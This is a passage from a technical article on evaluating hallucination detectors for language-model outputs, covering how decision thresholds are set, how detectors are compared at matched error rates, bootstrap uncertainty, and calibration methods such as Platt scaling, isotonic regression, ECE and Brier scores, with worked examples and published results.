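| One threshold per dataset, from its validation split | Labeled outputs of exactly the same kind |
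| One threshold per detector, from pooled validation data | A labeled mixture that resembles the outputs to be checked |
| The midpoint of the score's range | None |
| A threshold from other datasets | Labeled outputs from elsewhere, none of the user's own |
| Cross-fitting | Labeled outputs of the user's own, with none set aside |

A company that summarizes its own reports could pay someone to label a few hundred summaries and use them to set its own threshold. Someone who downloads a detector and runs it on whatever text they receive has no such labels, so a performance figure based on per-dataset thresholds is probably too optimistic for them.

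### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets the evaluator use every labeled output both to choose a threshold and to test one. The evaluator splits the outputs into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Each output then has a verdict from a threshold chosen without its label, and the evaluator computes F1 once over all the verdicts. Answers to the same question have to stay in the same part, because otherwise the evaluator would choose the threshold partly on near-copies of the test outputs.

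With ten answers, we can treat each one as its own part. For each answer, we find the threshold with the best F1 on the other nine, place it halfway between the neighboring scores, and apply it to the answer we left out. Detector B keeps its F1 of 0.857, because it still flags r1, r2 and r3 and misses only r4. Detector A's F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.444. Leaving out r3 raises A's best threshold to 1.7 nats, so A misses r3. Leaving out either r6 or r7, which are both correct, lowers the threshold to 0.6, so A flags the one left out.

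This test is harsh with so few answers because removing an answer tends to move the threshold in the direction that misjudges that answer. With hundreds of answers, the drop would usually be much smaller. The result also describes the procedure for setting thresholds rather than any single threshold, so whoever adopts detector A still has to choose one.

Recent evaluations still differ in whether they set thresholds on separate data. VidHalLoc, a video benchmark, froze its thresholds on 100 separate samples. DECK chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J on the evaluated data and used cross-fitting as a check. Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the same threshold maximizes both. If the cross-fitted result is close to the original, choosing the threshold on the evaluated data barely inflated the result. Separate samples avoid this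 inflation, but 100 of them give only a rough estimate of the best threshold. If half are hallucinated, recall at any given threshold has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

### A ranking that reversed

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) applied two of these rules to the same detectors. The researchers combined nine sets of human-checked news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The newest systems were BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which are now old. The articles come from two collections, CNN/DM and XSum. The detectors score how well an article supports a summary, so here a low score means a suspect summary.

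For the newest CNN/DM summaries, which come from four of the nine datasets, Tang and colleagues first gave each detector four thresholds, one from each dataset's validation split. They then gave each detector a single threshold for the whole group. These are the balanced accuracies in percent, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them:

| Detector | Four thresholds | One threshold |
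|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 ± 3.9 |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 ± 2.9 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 ± 3.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 ± 3.8 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 ± 4.1 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 ± 4.4 |

SummaC-Conv runs an entailment model on pairs of article and summary sentences, and a small trained network combines the results into a score. QuestEval generates questions from both texts and compares the answers. SummaC-Conv is 6.6 points ahead of QuestEval with four thresholds but 9.2 points behind with one.

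ChatGPT's balanced accuracy fell by 9.9 points, slightly more than SummaC-Conv's, even though ChatGPT answered yes or no and so had no threshold to tune. Unless Tang and colleagues queried it again between the two tables, its verdicts were the same both times, and the difference must come from the way the two calculations combine the datasets. I therefore doubt that SummaC-Conv's drop shows it depends on careful tuning.

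With four thresholds, the figure is an average of four balanced accuracies, weighted by the number of summaries in each dataset. With one threshold, it appears to be a single balanced accuracy over all the summaries. The two can differ widely when hallucinations are unevenly spread across datasets. Suppose two datasets have 100 summaries each, with 2 hallucinated in the first and 38 in the second. A detector classifies every summary in the first dataset correctly. In the second, it flags 19 of the 38 hallucinated summaries and passes 31 of the 62 correct ones. The average of the two balanced accuracies is 75%. Over all 200 summaries, recall is 21/40 and the share of correct summaries passed is 129/160, so balanced accuracy is 67%. The average is higher because it gives the 2 hallucinated summaries in the first dataset as much total weight as the 38 in the second.

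Very small datasets add to the problem. One of the four, Polytope, has only 34 validation and 34 test summaries in this group. Balanced accuracies on its test split range from 17.6% for QuestEval to 97.1% for SummaC-ZS, and all eight in the paper's table are multiples of 1/34. This would be expected if all 34 summaries had the same label, because balanced accuracy would then equal the share judged correctly. The summaries were probably all correct, since ChatGPT's 94.1% would then mean that it passed 32 of the 34, while QuestEval would have flagged 28.

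A threshold could be this poor if the validation split contained a single hallucinated summary. Balanced accuracy would give that summary half the weight, so the search would choose a threshold that flags it, even if that threshold also flagged most of the correct summaries. This is a guess, but it would explain why detectors that score similarly elsewhere score so differently here. Without Polytope, the weighted averages are 70.1% for SummaC-Conv and 66.7% for QuestEval, so these 34 summaries account for about half of SummaC-Conv's lead.

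On XSum, by contrast, the five scored detectors come in the same order under both rules, and none changes by more than 3 points. ChatGPT's yes/no verdicts score 62.6% in one table and 62.7% in the other. About half of the newest XSum summaries contain an error, compared with 10% to 13% for CNN/DM, and there were 777 validation summaries, compared with 459 for CNN/DM.

A single threshold may not suit both collections. For every detector, Tang and colleagues chose a higher threshold on average for CNN/DM than for XSum. They explain that XSum summaries paraphrase more, which lowers the scores of even correct summaries, while CNN/DM summaries usually stay close to the article, so even a small deviation can be an error.

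### Thresholds from other datasets

Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, object that users often have no labels from the dataset they want to check. They tested five detectors on four datasets, setting the thresholds for each dataset on the other three. One dataset was the newest XSum summaries in AggreFact. Another was HaluEval, which includes hallucinated summaries that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The other two were sets of dialogue summaries from the TofuEval benchmark.

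On XSum, SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, compared with 65.0% in AggreFact, which set the threshold on XSum's own validation data. QuestEval fell from 59.5% to 51.3%, but QAFactEval lost only 1.5 points. AlignScore, an entailment-based detector trained on 4.7 million examples from many tasks, reached 70.2% and was the best of the five on all four datasets.

These results don't show how well a carefully chosen outside threshold would do. HaluEval has about 20,000 summaries and TofuEval about 1,500. If Chandler and colleagues simply pooled the data, which the paper doesn't specify, HaluEval's artificial errors largely determined the threshold for XSum. A threshold set on a dataset more like XSum might have worked better.

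They also compare thresholds set on other data with the best threshold on each test set, and report large losses. Part of that loss arises because choosing a threshold on the test data inflates the score used as the baseline. The 14-point drop for SummaC-Conv is better evidence because both of its thresholds came from data other than the test set.

Chandler and colleagues suggest three reasons why the best threshold differs between datasets, which they call speculative. Summary length may matter because many detectors average over sentences, the datasets contain different shares of hallucinated summaries, and some texts may be inherently harder to check. The second reason is less convincing for balanced accuracy, the measure they use, because changing the share of hallucinated summaries alone doesn't move its best threshold. Having few hallucinated examples does make that threshold harder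 to find. A change in the share would move the best threshold for F1 or plain accuracy.

Their own method asks GPT-4 several differently worded yes/no questions and combines the answers with a model trained on the other three datasets. It reaches 71.9% on XSum, against AlignScore's 70.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favors their method, because the main table gives, for each dataset, the best of 16 ways of combining the answers, chosen by test results. With the same five questions, 14 of the 16 scored below AlignScore on XSum.

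### The midpoint of the range

A threshold halfway between the lowest and highest possible score, which is 0.5 for most checkers, needs no labels. Tang, Laban and Durrett use this midpoint in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a family of small fact-checking models and a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark originally combined ten datasets of claims, most of them written by language models, with human labels showing whether a document supports each claim. They want checkers that work on new tasks without tuning, and they argue that small changes to the threshold have little effect because most scores lie near the ends of the range.

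An appendix repeats the test with thresholds tuned on each dataset's validation split. These are average balanced accuracies in percent:

| Detector | Midpoint | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 61.0 | 62.9 |

The paper describes the two sets of results as qualitatively similar. MiniCheck-FT5 stays first, but SummaC-Conv rises from fifth place to third. The size of its gain is slightly uncertain because its ten tuned results average 70.6, while the printed overall figure is 71.3. The same 71.3 is printed for LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, so there is probably a copying error. The gain is at least 8 points with either average.

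Training can improve results at the 0.5 midpoint both by ordering scores better and by moving them to the correct side of 0.5. MiniCheck-FT5 was trained partly on synthetic examples that GPT-4 helped to write. When trained without them, the same model scores 59.9% at the midpoint and 69.1% with tuned thresholds. The synthetic examples add 14.8 points at the midpoint and 6.0 with tuned thresholds, which suggests that more than half of the gain at the midpoint came from better placement of the scores. Better placement helps someone who has no labels, but someone who can tune the threshold would benefit much less from it.

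The newest XSum summaries also appear in LLM-AggreFact, so the three rules can be compared on the same kind of data:

| Detector | Own validation split | Midpoint | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 69.6 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| QAFactEval | 63.9 and 63.7 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| SummaC-ZS | 56.4 and 67.2 | 61.5 | 53.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 65.0 and 69.7 | 54.5 | 50.9 |

Where the first column has two numbers, the first comes from Tang and colleagues and the second from *MiniCheck*. The two numbers for each SummaC detector differ partly because *MiniCheck* compared summaries with whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. In *MiniCheck*, SummaC-Conv matches AlignScore with tuned thresholds but is at least 16 points behind under either of the other rules. AlignScore's results hardly depend on the rule, which may matter more to a user without labels than a point or two of accuracy.

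The midpoint also depends on how the range is defined. Detector B's midpoint is 0.5, where B flags everything and has an F1 of 0.571. Detector A's score is an entropy, so its upper limit depends on the number of sampled answers. With ten samples, the midpoint is 1.15 nats and A's F1 is 0.75. With twenty samples, the midpoint is 1.5 nats and the same ten scores give an F1 of 0.571. Perplexity has no upper limit, so it has no midpoint.

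### Equal balanced accuracy, different errors

Checkers with similar summary scores can behave very differently, even when their thresholds are set by the same rule. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined five leading checkers on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact, with all thresholds at 0.5. The benchmark then had 11 datasets, and its public leaderboard ranked checkers by their average balanced accuracy. When the study began, the top two were Bespoke-7B, a larger model in the MiniCheck series, and GPT-4-turbo, with reported averages of 77.4% and 76.2%.

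Even that order depends on how the datasets are counted, although the verdicts stay the same. Godbole and Jia treat the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, which puts GPT-4-turbo ahead of Bespoke-7B on the validation data, 76.9% to 76.7%. If the average of the four parts counts as one dataset, Bespoke-7B leads, 76.2% to 75.8%.

The error rates differ far more than the averages. Godbole and Jia treat supported claims as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of hallucinations missed. Here are some of their results in percent:

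| Dataset | Checker | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 60.8 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-7B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 46.8 |
| MediaSum | GPT-4-turbo | 68.5 | 59.3 | 3.7 |
| MediaSum | MiniCheck-Roberta | 68.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 |
| WiCE | GPT-4-turbo | 79.8 | 25.6 | 14.8 |
| WiCE | Bespoke-7B | 85.3 | 13.7 | 15.7 |

On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from experts in 32 fields, the two checkers make nearly opposite errors. The validation split has about 3,770 sentences, 22% of them unsupported. GPT-4-turbo would flag roughly 1,370 sentences and Bespoke-7B roughly 1,930, so a reviewer would have about 560 more flagged sentences to read with Bespoke-7B.

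On MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, people found 19% to 20% of the sentences unsupported, depending on the model that wrote the summaries. As checkers, GPT-4-turbo flagged 6% to 13% and MiniCheck-Roberta flagged 30% to 36%. Using the share of flagged sentences to estimate the hallucination rate would therefore give a figure far too low with GPT-4-turbo and far too high with MiniCheck-Roberta, even though their balanced accuracies are almost equal.

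Tuning for balanced accuracy doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Godbole and Jia tuned Bespoke-7B's threshold on one language model's outputs in RAGTruth, then estimated the hallucination rates of the other five models. On RAGTruth's CNN/DM news summaries, estimates using the default threshold were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. The average error was 14.8 points with the threshold that had the highest balanced accuracy, and 1.9 points with one chosen to match the known hallucination rate.

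The reason is that balanced accuracy gives hallucinated outputs half the total weight, however rare they are. Suppose 5% of outputs are hallucinated, and a threshold catches 80% of them while flagging 20% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but it flags 23% of all outputs. The tuning data also matters. When Godbole and Jia tuned for balanced accuracy on outputs from GPT-3.5, which hallucinated least, the average error rose to 37 points, probably because there were so few hallucinations to set the threshold with.

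### Matching the detectors at one error rate

A fairer comparison fixes one kind of error and measures the other. The WiCE rows allow this because the two checkers happen to have nearly equal false-alarm rates. WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia with the documents they cite, and its validation split has about 234 unsupported claims and 115 supported ones. The percentages correspond to 17 false alarms and 60 missed unsupported claims for GPT-4-turbo, and 18 false alarms and 32 missed unsupported claims for Bespoke-7B. Bespoke-7B is clearly the better checker on this dataset at that false-alarm rate.

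The ExpertQA rows don't support such a conclusion, because one checker has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms. Adjusting one threshold until the false-alarm rates match would show which checker detects more hallucinations at that rate.

In the ten-answer example, the result depends on the quantity we match:

| Matched on | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers flagged | F1 0.75 | F1 0.75 |
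| No false alarms | finds 2 of 4 hallucinations | finds 3 of 4 |
| All four hallucinations found | 3 false alarms | 6 false alarms |

The detectors tie at four flags, but B is better if false alarms are unacceptable, and A is better if every hallucination must be caught. A matched comparison should therefore use a rate that matters for the intended use, chosen before anyone sees the results.

The thresholds still have to come from separate data. To allow a false-alarm rate of 5%, an evaluator sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of the correct outputs in the validation set, using only those outputs. With 100 correct outputs, the threshold depends on the five or so highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate will typically differ from 5% by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000, the typical difference is about 0.7 points.

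The rates on the test data will therefore not match exactly, so the evaluator should report both error rates for each detector. If one detector has higher recall but also more false alarms, part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold. It is also common, and easier, to compare the detectors by reading each one's recall off its test ROC curve at a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but the result describes the detectors' scores rather than thresholds a user could have set in advance.

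### Placing a yes/no judge beside a scored detector

A judge that answers only yes or no has a single false-alarm rate, so the scored detector has to match it:

1. Measure the judge's false-alarm rate on the validation data.
2. Set the detector's threshold to give the same rate on the same data.
3. Run both on the test data and compare their recall, checking that their false-alarm rates are still close.

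In the ten-answer example, the judge finds three hallucinations with one false alarm. To keep the example small, we can match the detectors to the judge on the same ten answers. At one false alarm, detectors A and B also find three hallucinations each, so they equal the judge, even though the judge has a higher AUROC than B. Matching on recall is also worthwhile, because B can find the same three without a false alarm.

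Tied scores can make it impossible to match the detector's false-alarm rate exactly to the judge's. Suppose one threshold gives the detector a false-alarm rate of 10% and a recall of 50%, the next lower one gives 20% and 70%, and the judge's false-alarm rate is 14%. Using the lower threshold for a random 40% of outputs and the higher one for the rest gives an expected false-alarm rate of 14% and an expected recall of 58%. Linear interpolation between two points is therefore valid on a ROC curve, but not on a precision–recall curve. Few people would deploy a detector that decides at random, but the calculation allows a fair comparison with the judge's recall at the same false-alarm rate.

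The same method would settle the MediaSum comparison. GPT-4-turbo finds 40.7% of unsupported sentences with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, while MiniCheck-Roberta finds 62.7% with a rate of 25.1%. Because MiniCheck-Roberta produces scores, its threshold could be made much stricter. Its recall at a 3.7% false-alarm rate would show which detector is better for a user who can tolerate few false alarms, but the published results don't include that figure.

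### How certain the difference is

A difference between two detectors on one test set may be due to the particular outputs in it. The usual check is a paired bootstrap. The evaluator randomly draws outputs from the test set, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size, and compares both detectors on it. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Using the same sample for both detectors cancels out much of the variation they share, since an unusually hard sample is hard for both.

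*MiniCheck* uses a paired bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions to mark which checkers are statistically indistinguishable from the best one on each dataset. Its main results use the midpoint as the threshold, so keeping it fixed throughout the bootstrap is correct. If the threshold came from validation data, keeping it fixed would leave out a source of uncertainty, because other validation data would have led to a different threshold.

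At their best thresholds on the ten answers, detector A is wrong about r4 and r5, and detector B is wrong only about r4. If the thresholds stay fixed, A can't be more accurate than B in any bootstrap sample, because their verdicts differ only on r5, which B gets right. The detectors tie in the roughly 35% of samples that don't contain r5 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and B is more accurate in the rest. The bootstrap is therefore misleading, because it makes B look almost certainly better on the evidence of one answer.

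Choosing the threshold anew in each repetition includes the missing uncertainty:

1. Draw one sample with replacement from the validation data and another from the test data.
2. Choose each detector's threshold on the validation sample, using the original rule.
3. Apply both thresholds to the test sample and record the difference in F1, or in recall if the rule fixes a false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

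If there is only one labeled set, the evaluator can choose the thresholds on the sample drawn from it and test them on the outputs left out of the draw, which on average make up about 37% of a large set. Suppose the draw contains r4 three times, r6 and r7 twice each, and r1, r5 and r8 once each. With r4 counted three times, B gets its best F1 by flagging everything, while A gets its best F1 with a threshold of 0.6 nats. On the four answers left out, r2, r3, r9 and r10, A makes no mistakes and B raises two false alarms. A can now win some repetitions, as should be possible with so little data.

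Anyone who cross-fits within a bootstrap sample has to keep all copies of an output in the same part. Otherwise the output's label helps set the threshold applied to it. Outputs that share a question or a source document should also be drawn as a group. Ten sentences from one summary carry less information than ten from different summaries, so drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow.

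## Turning scores into probabilities

Detector A can have a well-chosen threshold of 1.4 nats and detector B one of 0.96, but neither number tells a user how likely a flagged answer is to be hallucinated. Calibration replaces both scales with that likelihood. Let Y be 1 if an output is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct, and let S be its score. The score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, explain why the condition is on the score rather than on the output itself. A particular answer is already either right or wrong, so its own probability would be 0 or 1, and nobody could learn such probabilities without seeing every possible answer. A score of 0.7 therefore describes the group of outputs that get 0.7. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language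 Models* (2026) adds that calibration belongs to a score together with a distribution of questions and answers, so a detector can be calibrated on trivia and badly off on legal summaries.

An evaluator fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on labeled validation outputs, then applies it unchanged to new outputs. Scores described as "calibrated" aren't always probabilities obtained this way. The "Calibrated Entropy Score" in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows where an answer's token entropies fall among those in calibration data, so a value of 0.9 means unusually high entropy, not a 90% chance of hallucination.

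### Fitting a curve

Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *s* + *b*)))

The evaluator finds *a* and *b* by logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. The formula accepts any number, so it works for an entropy with no fixed upper limit. Fitting it to the ten answers gives *a* = 2.41 and *b* = −3.12 for detector A, and *a* = 29.65 and *b* = −28.28 for detector B, whose scores all lie within 0.11 of one another. A's score of 1.4 nats becomes a probability of 0.56, and B's score of 0.97 becomes 0.62.

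Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fewer labels than the more flexible methods, but it can be wrong if the true relationship between score and probability isn't S-shaped. B ranks three hallucinated answers above all the correct ones, so a good map would rise steeply between scores of 0.95 and 0.97. But the fourth hallucinated answer, r4, has B's lowest score and flattens the whole curve, so the correct r6 gets a probability of 0.47 and the hallucinated r3 gets only 0.62.

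Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T, and starts from a probability *p*:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/T))

The quantity *z* is called the logit. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1. An entropy of 1.4 nats has no logit, because the formula would need the logarithm of a negative number. Mapping the entropy to a value between 0 and 1 makes the calculation possible, but 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so whichever entropy was arbitrarily mapped to 0.5 still gets a probability of 0.5.

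Temperature scaling doesn't help detector B, even though its logits are usable. All its scores stay above 0.5 at every finite temperature, although only four of the ten answers are hallucinated. The best fit is an infinite temperature, which turns every score into 0.5. Temperature scaling is meant for probabilities that are too extreme in both directions. Detommaso and colleagues use a more flexible version, linear scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it could correct B's bias. Scores of exactly 0 or 1, such as those from a judge, have infinite logits, so both methods require moving them slightly inward first.

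### Pooling outputs

In histogram binning, the evaluator sorts the validation outputs into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of hallucinated outputs in its bin. This method doesn't assume a shape for the curve relating scores to probabilities. Equal-width bins need scores with a fixed range, but bins with equal numbers of outputs work on any scale, including entropy.

With two bins of five, both detectors have one hallucinated answer in the lower bin and three in the upper, so every answer gets a probability of 0.2 or 0.6 and the difference between the detectors disappears. With five bins of two, B's probabilities from the lowest pair to the highest are 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The lowest pair gets the same probability as the second-highest, which might be a real pattern or an accident of r4. Two answers per bin are too few to tell. The hallucinated share in a bin of 100 outputs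 has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, compared with up to 16 in a bin of ten. Getting the smaller error in each of ten bins takes about 1,000 labeled outputs.

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a toolkit for uncertainty scores, uses binning to show users a readable confidence value, but cautions that the value's quality depends heavily on the size and diversity of the calibration data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) also objects that binning can reorder the outputs unpredictably.

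Isotonic regression rules out such reordering. It finds the probabilities with the smallest squared error among all those that never fall as the score rises:

1. Sort the outputs from the lowest score to the highest and write 1 for each hallucinated one and 0 for each correct one.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, pool the two groups and give both their average.
3. Repeat until no neighbors are out of order.

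Detector A's labels in this order are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first 1, from r4, comes just before r7's 0, so we pool the two and give each their average, 1/2. That is still higher than the next label, r6's 0, so we add r6 to the pool and all three get 1/3. Pooling r3 and r5 gives both 1/2. Detector B's labels are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. We pool r4, which comes first, with the six correct answers after it, so all seven get 1/7.

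| Detector | Raw scores | Answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 to 0.5 | r10, r9, r8 | 0 |
| A | 0.7 to 1.1 | r4, r7, r6 | 1/3 |
| A | 1.4 to 1.6 | r3, r5 | 1/2 |
| A | 1.8 to 2.1 | r2, r1 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 to 0.95 | r4, r9, r10, r7, r8, r5, r6 | 1/7 |
| B | 0.97 to 0.99 | r3, r2, r1 | 1 |

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so it also works with entropy. At the lowest and highest scores, it can assign a probability of 0 or 1 based on only two or three answers. It also creates ties, because it pools neighboring scores into groups and gives each group a single probability. The 2024 LM-Polygraph benchmark uses a variant called centered isotonic regression, which avoids most of these ties by joining the centers of the groups with straight lines.

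With enough data, isotonic regression can correct very poorly calibrated scores. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the confidence that three models state in words on seven datasets. The target is the model's capability on a question rather than the correctness of one response. The calibration error (defined below) falls in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 0.322 to 0.038. In the other two, it was already below 0.015 and rose slightly after the regression.

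### Measuring what remains

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far scores are from true probabilities. The evaluator sorts test outputs into bins by score and computes

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |share hallucinated − average score|

Detector B's raw scores average 0.937 and four in ten answers are hallucinated, so with a single bin the ECE is 0.537. With ten equal-width bins, it is 0.537 or 0.561, depending on whether r9's score of 0.90, which is on a bin boundary, goes in the lower or upper bin. With a separate bin for each score, it is 0.573.

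Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a detector gives 100 outputs a score of 0.62 and another 100 a score of 0.68, and the true hallucination rates are 72% and 58%. In one bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average score and the average rate are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0, although every score is off by 0.10. With narrow bins, chance can raise the ECE even when the scores are accurate. If a perfectly calibrated detector scores 1,000 outputs close to 0.5, the ECE will average about 0.04 with 100 outputs per bin and 0.12 with 10.

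Expected calibration errors (ECEs) are hard to compare across papers that use different bins. Chandler and colleagues use eight bins, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes a version with 20 bins that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) also reports adaptive calibration error, which puts equal numbers of outputs in the bins so that each bin's estimate uses a similar amount of data.

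ECE also depends on the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 if it is right 85% of the time and 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time, though in both cases its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between models' calibration errors and their accuracy, and attributes much of the apparent advantage of stronger models to this effect. Comparisons of detectors' ECEs should therefore use the same set of answers.

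The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the label, so lower is better. It combines two properties that are worth separating:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + prevalence × (1 − prevalence)

Reliability is the average squared gap between a probability and the hallucination rate among outputs given that probability, so it should be low. Resolution is the average squared gap between those rates and the overall prevalence, so it should be high. The last term is the Brier score of always predicting the prevalence, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Detommaso and colleagues use an equivalent split and note that a detector can have a lower Brier score than another but be worse calibrated. The split requires outputs that share a score. If every score is different, each group contains one output and the whole Brier score counts as reliability.

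Detector B's raw scores have a Brier score of 0.515, far worse than always saying 0.4. A's can't have one, because some of them exceed 1. Here is what the different maps achieve on the ten answers:

| Map | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Histogram binning, two bins of five | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Platt scaling | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.117 | 0.086 |

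Detectors A and B tie under binning, but A is better under Platt scaling and B is better under isotonic regression. A Brier score after calibration therefore depends on both the detector and the calibration map. Isotonic regression works well for B because it can represent the jump at the top of B's ranking, which Platt scaling smooths away. With isotonic regression, A's resolution is 0.123 and B's is 0.154.

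All these figures come from the answers used to fit the maps. For binning and isotonic regression, reliability on those answers is always zero, because each probability is the hallucination rate of its own group. Near-zero calibration error on the fitting data is therefore no evidence of calibration on new outputs. If we fit isotonic regression on nine answers, interpolating linearly between neighboring scores, and test it on the tenth, the Brier score over all ten rounds is 0.318 for A and 0.142 for B. Always predicting the hallucination rate of the other nine answers scores 0.296, so A's map is worse than using no detector. Leaving out one answer is a harsh test with so little data, but it shows how much of the 0.117 came from fitting the labels.

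### What calibration leaves alone

Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling both keep the order of the outputs, so AUROC stays at 0.833 for A and 0.750 for B. Isotonic regression raises these values to 0.896 and 0.875 on the fitting data because it turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which AUROC counts as half correct. On new data, the ties can also lower AUROC because pooling removes any real difference within a group.

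In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared three ways to turn confidence scores into values between 0 and 1, using more than 50 language models. Their tasks, such as multiplying matrices, have a single correct output, so labeling doesn't depend on a judge that could make mistakes. Binning gave the lowest ECE for both single items and whole lines, but harmed the ranking. Min–max rescaling and a standardized score passed through an S-shaped curve had higher ECE, as expected, because neither learns from labels.

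Amit and colleagues then report each measure with the calibration map that suits it best. A user can do something similar by sorting outputs by the raw score and reading the calibrated score as a probability. But the ECE and AUROC then apply to different scores, so a system that sorts by the calibrated score will not get the reported AUROC.

A constant score equal to the prevalence has perfect reliability but zero resolution, an example also used in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Real detectors can come close to this. Detommaso and colleagues calibrated a P(True) score for four language models on the MathQA mathematics questions. Four of their five calibration methods had the same average accuracy, 0.7779, and Brier scores of 0.1727 or 0.1728. Always giving the prevalence would produce a Brier score of 0.7779 × 0.2221 ≈ 0.1728, so the calibrated scores had evidently become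 almost constant. Accuracy had still risen from 0.31, because the raw scores put most answers on the wrong side of 0.5. Similarly, the method with the lowest ECE in *HalluScan* has an AUROC of only 0.527.

After successful calibration, about 70% of outputs with a score of 0.7 are hallucinated in the population that supplied the validation data, whichever detector gave the score. It therefore makes sense to use the same cut-off for both detectors. With isotonic regression and a cut-off of 0.5, A flags r1, r2, r3 and r5, and B flags r1, r2 and r3, just as they do at their best thresholds.

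Detectors A and B can both be calibrated and still give r4 different probabilities of hallucination, 1/3 and 1/7, because each number is the hallucination rate in a different group of outputs. Calibration also doesn't show which detector better separates hallucinated from non-hallucinated outputs. AUROC or resolution, computed for both detectors on the same test outputs, measures that.

Scores that fall outside the range 0 to 1 can be included in a calibration comparison if Platt scaling or isotonic regression first maps them to probabilities. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) instead excludes many of the 28 methods surveyed in *LM-Polygraph* because their scores lack that range. This is reasonable in a test of unmodified scores, since mapping them would have meant evaluating each method together with its map.

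### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed a weaker requirement that ignores the scale altogether. A score is rank-calibrated if the average correctness of outputs falls whenever the uncertainty score rises. Write U for the score and reg(u) for the average correctness of outputs with score u. The condition is that, for every u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

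Under rank calibration, an output among the 10% least uncertain should also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between an output's rank from least uncertain and its rank from highest expected correctness. To estimate it, Huang and colleagues group the outputs into bins of equal count and compare each bin's two ranks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this measure alongside ECE and the Brier score.

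Correctness can be a graded value, such as the word overlap with a reference, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for labeling answers, but any bias in the overlap measure remains. The error again depends on the choice of bins. For the ten answers, it is 0 for both detectors with two bins of five and 0.20 for both with five bins of two.

Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly monotone map can turn a score into a calibrated probability exactly when the score is rank-calibrated. Platt scaling therefore can't correct a score if outputs in the middle of its range are hallucinated more often than those at the top. Isotonic regression isn't strictly monotone, so Huang and colleagues go too far when they say it has the same limit. It pools the groups that are out of order, and the pooled scores satisfy the condition, as A's four groups do on the data used to fit them.

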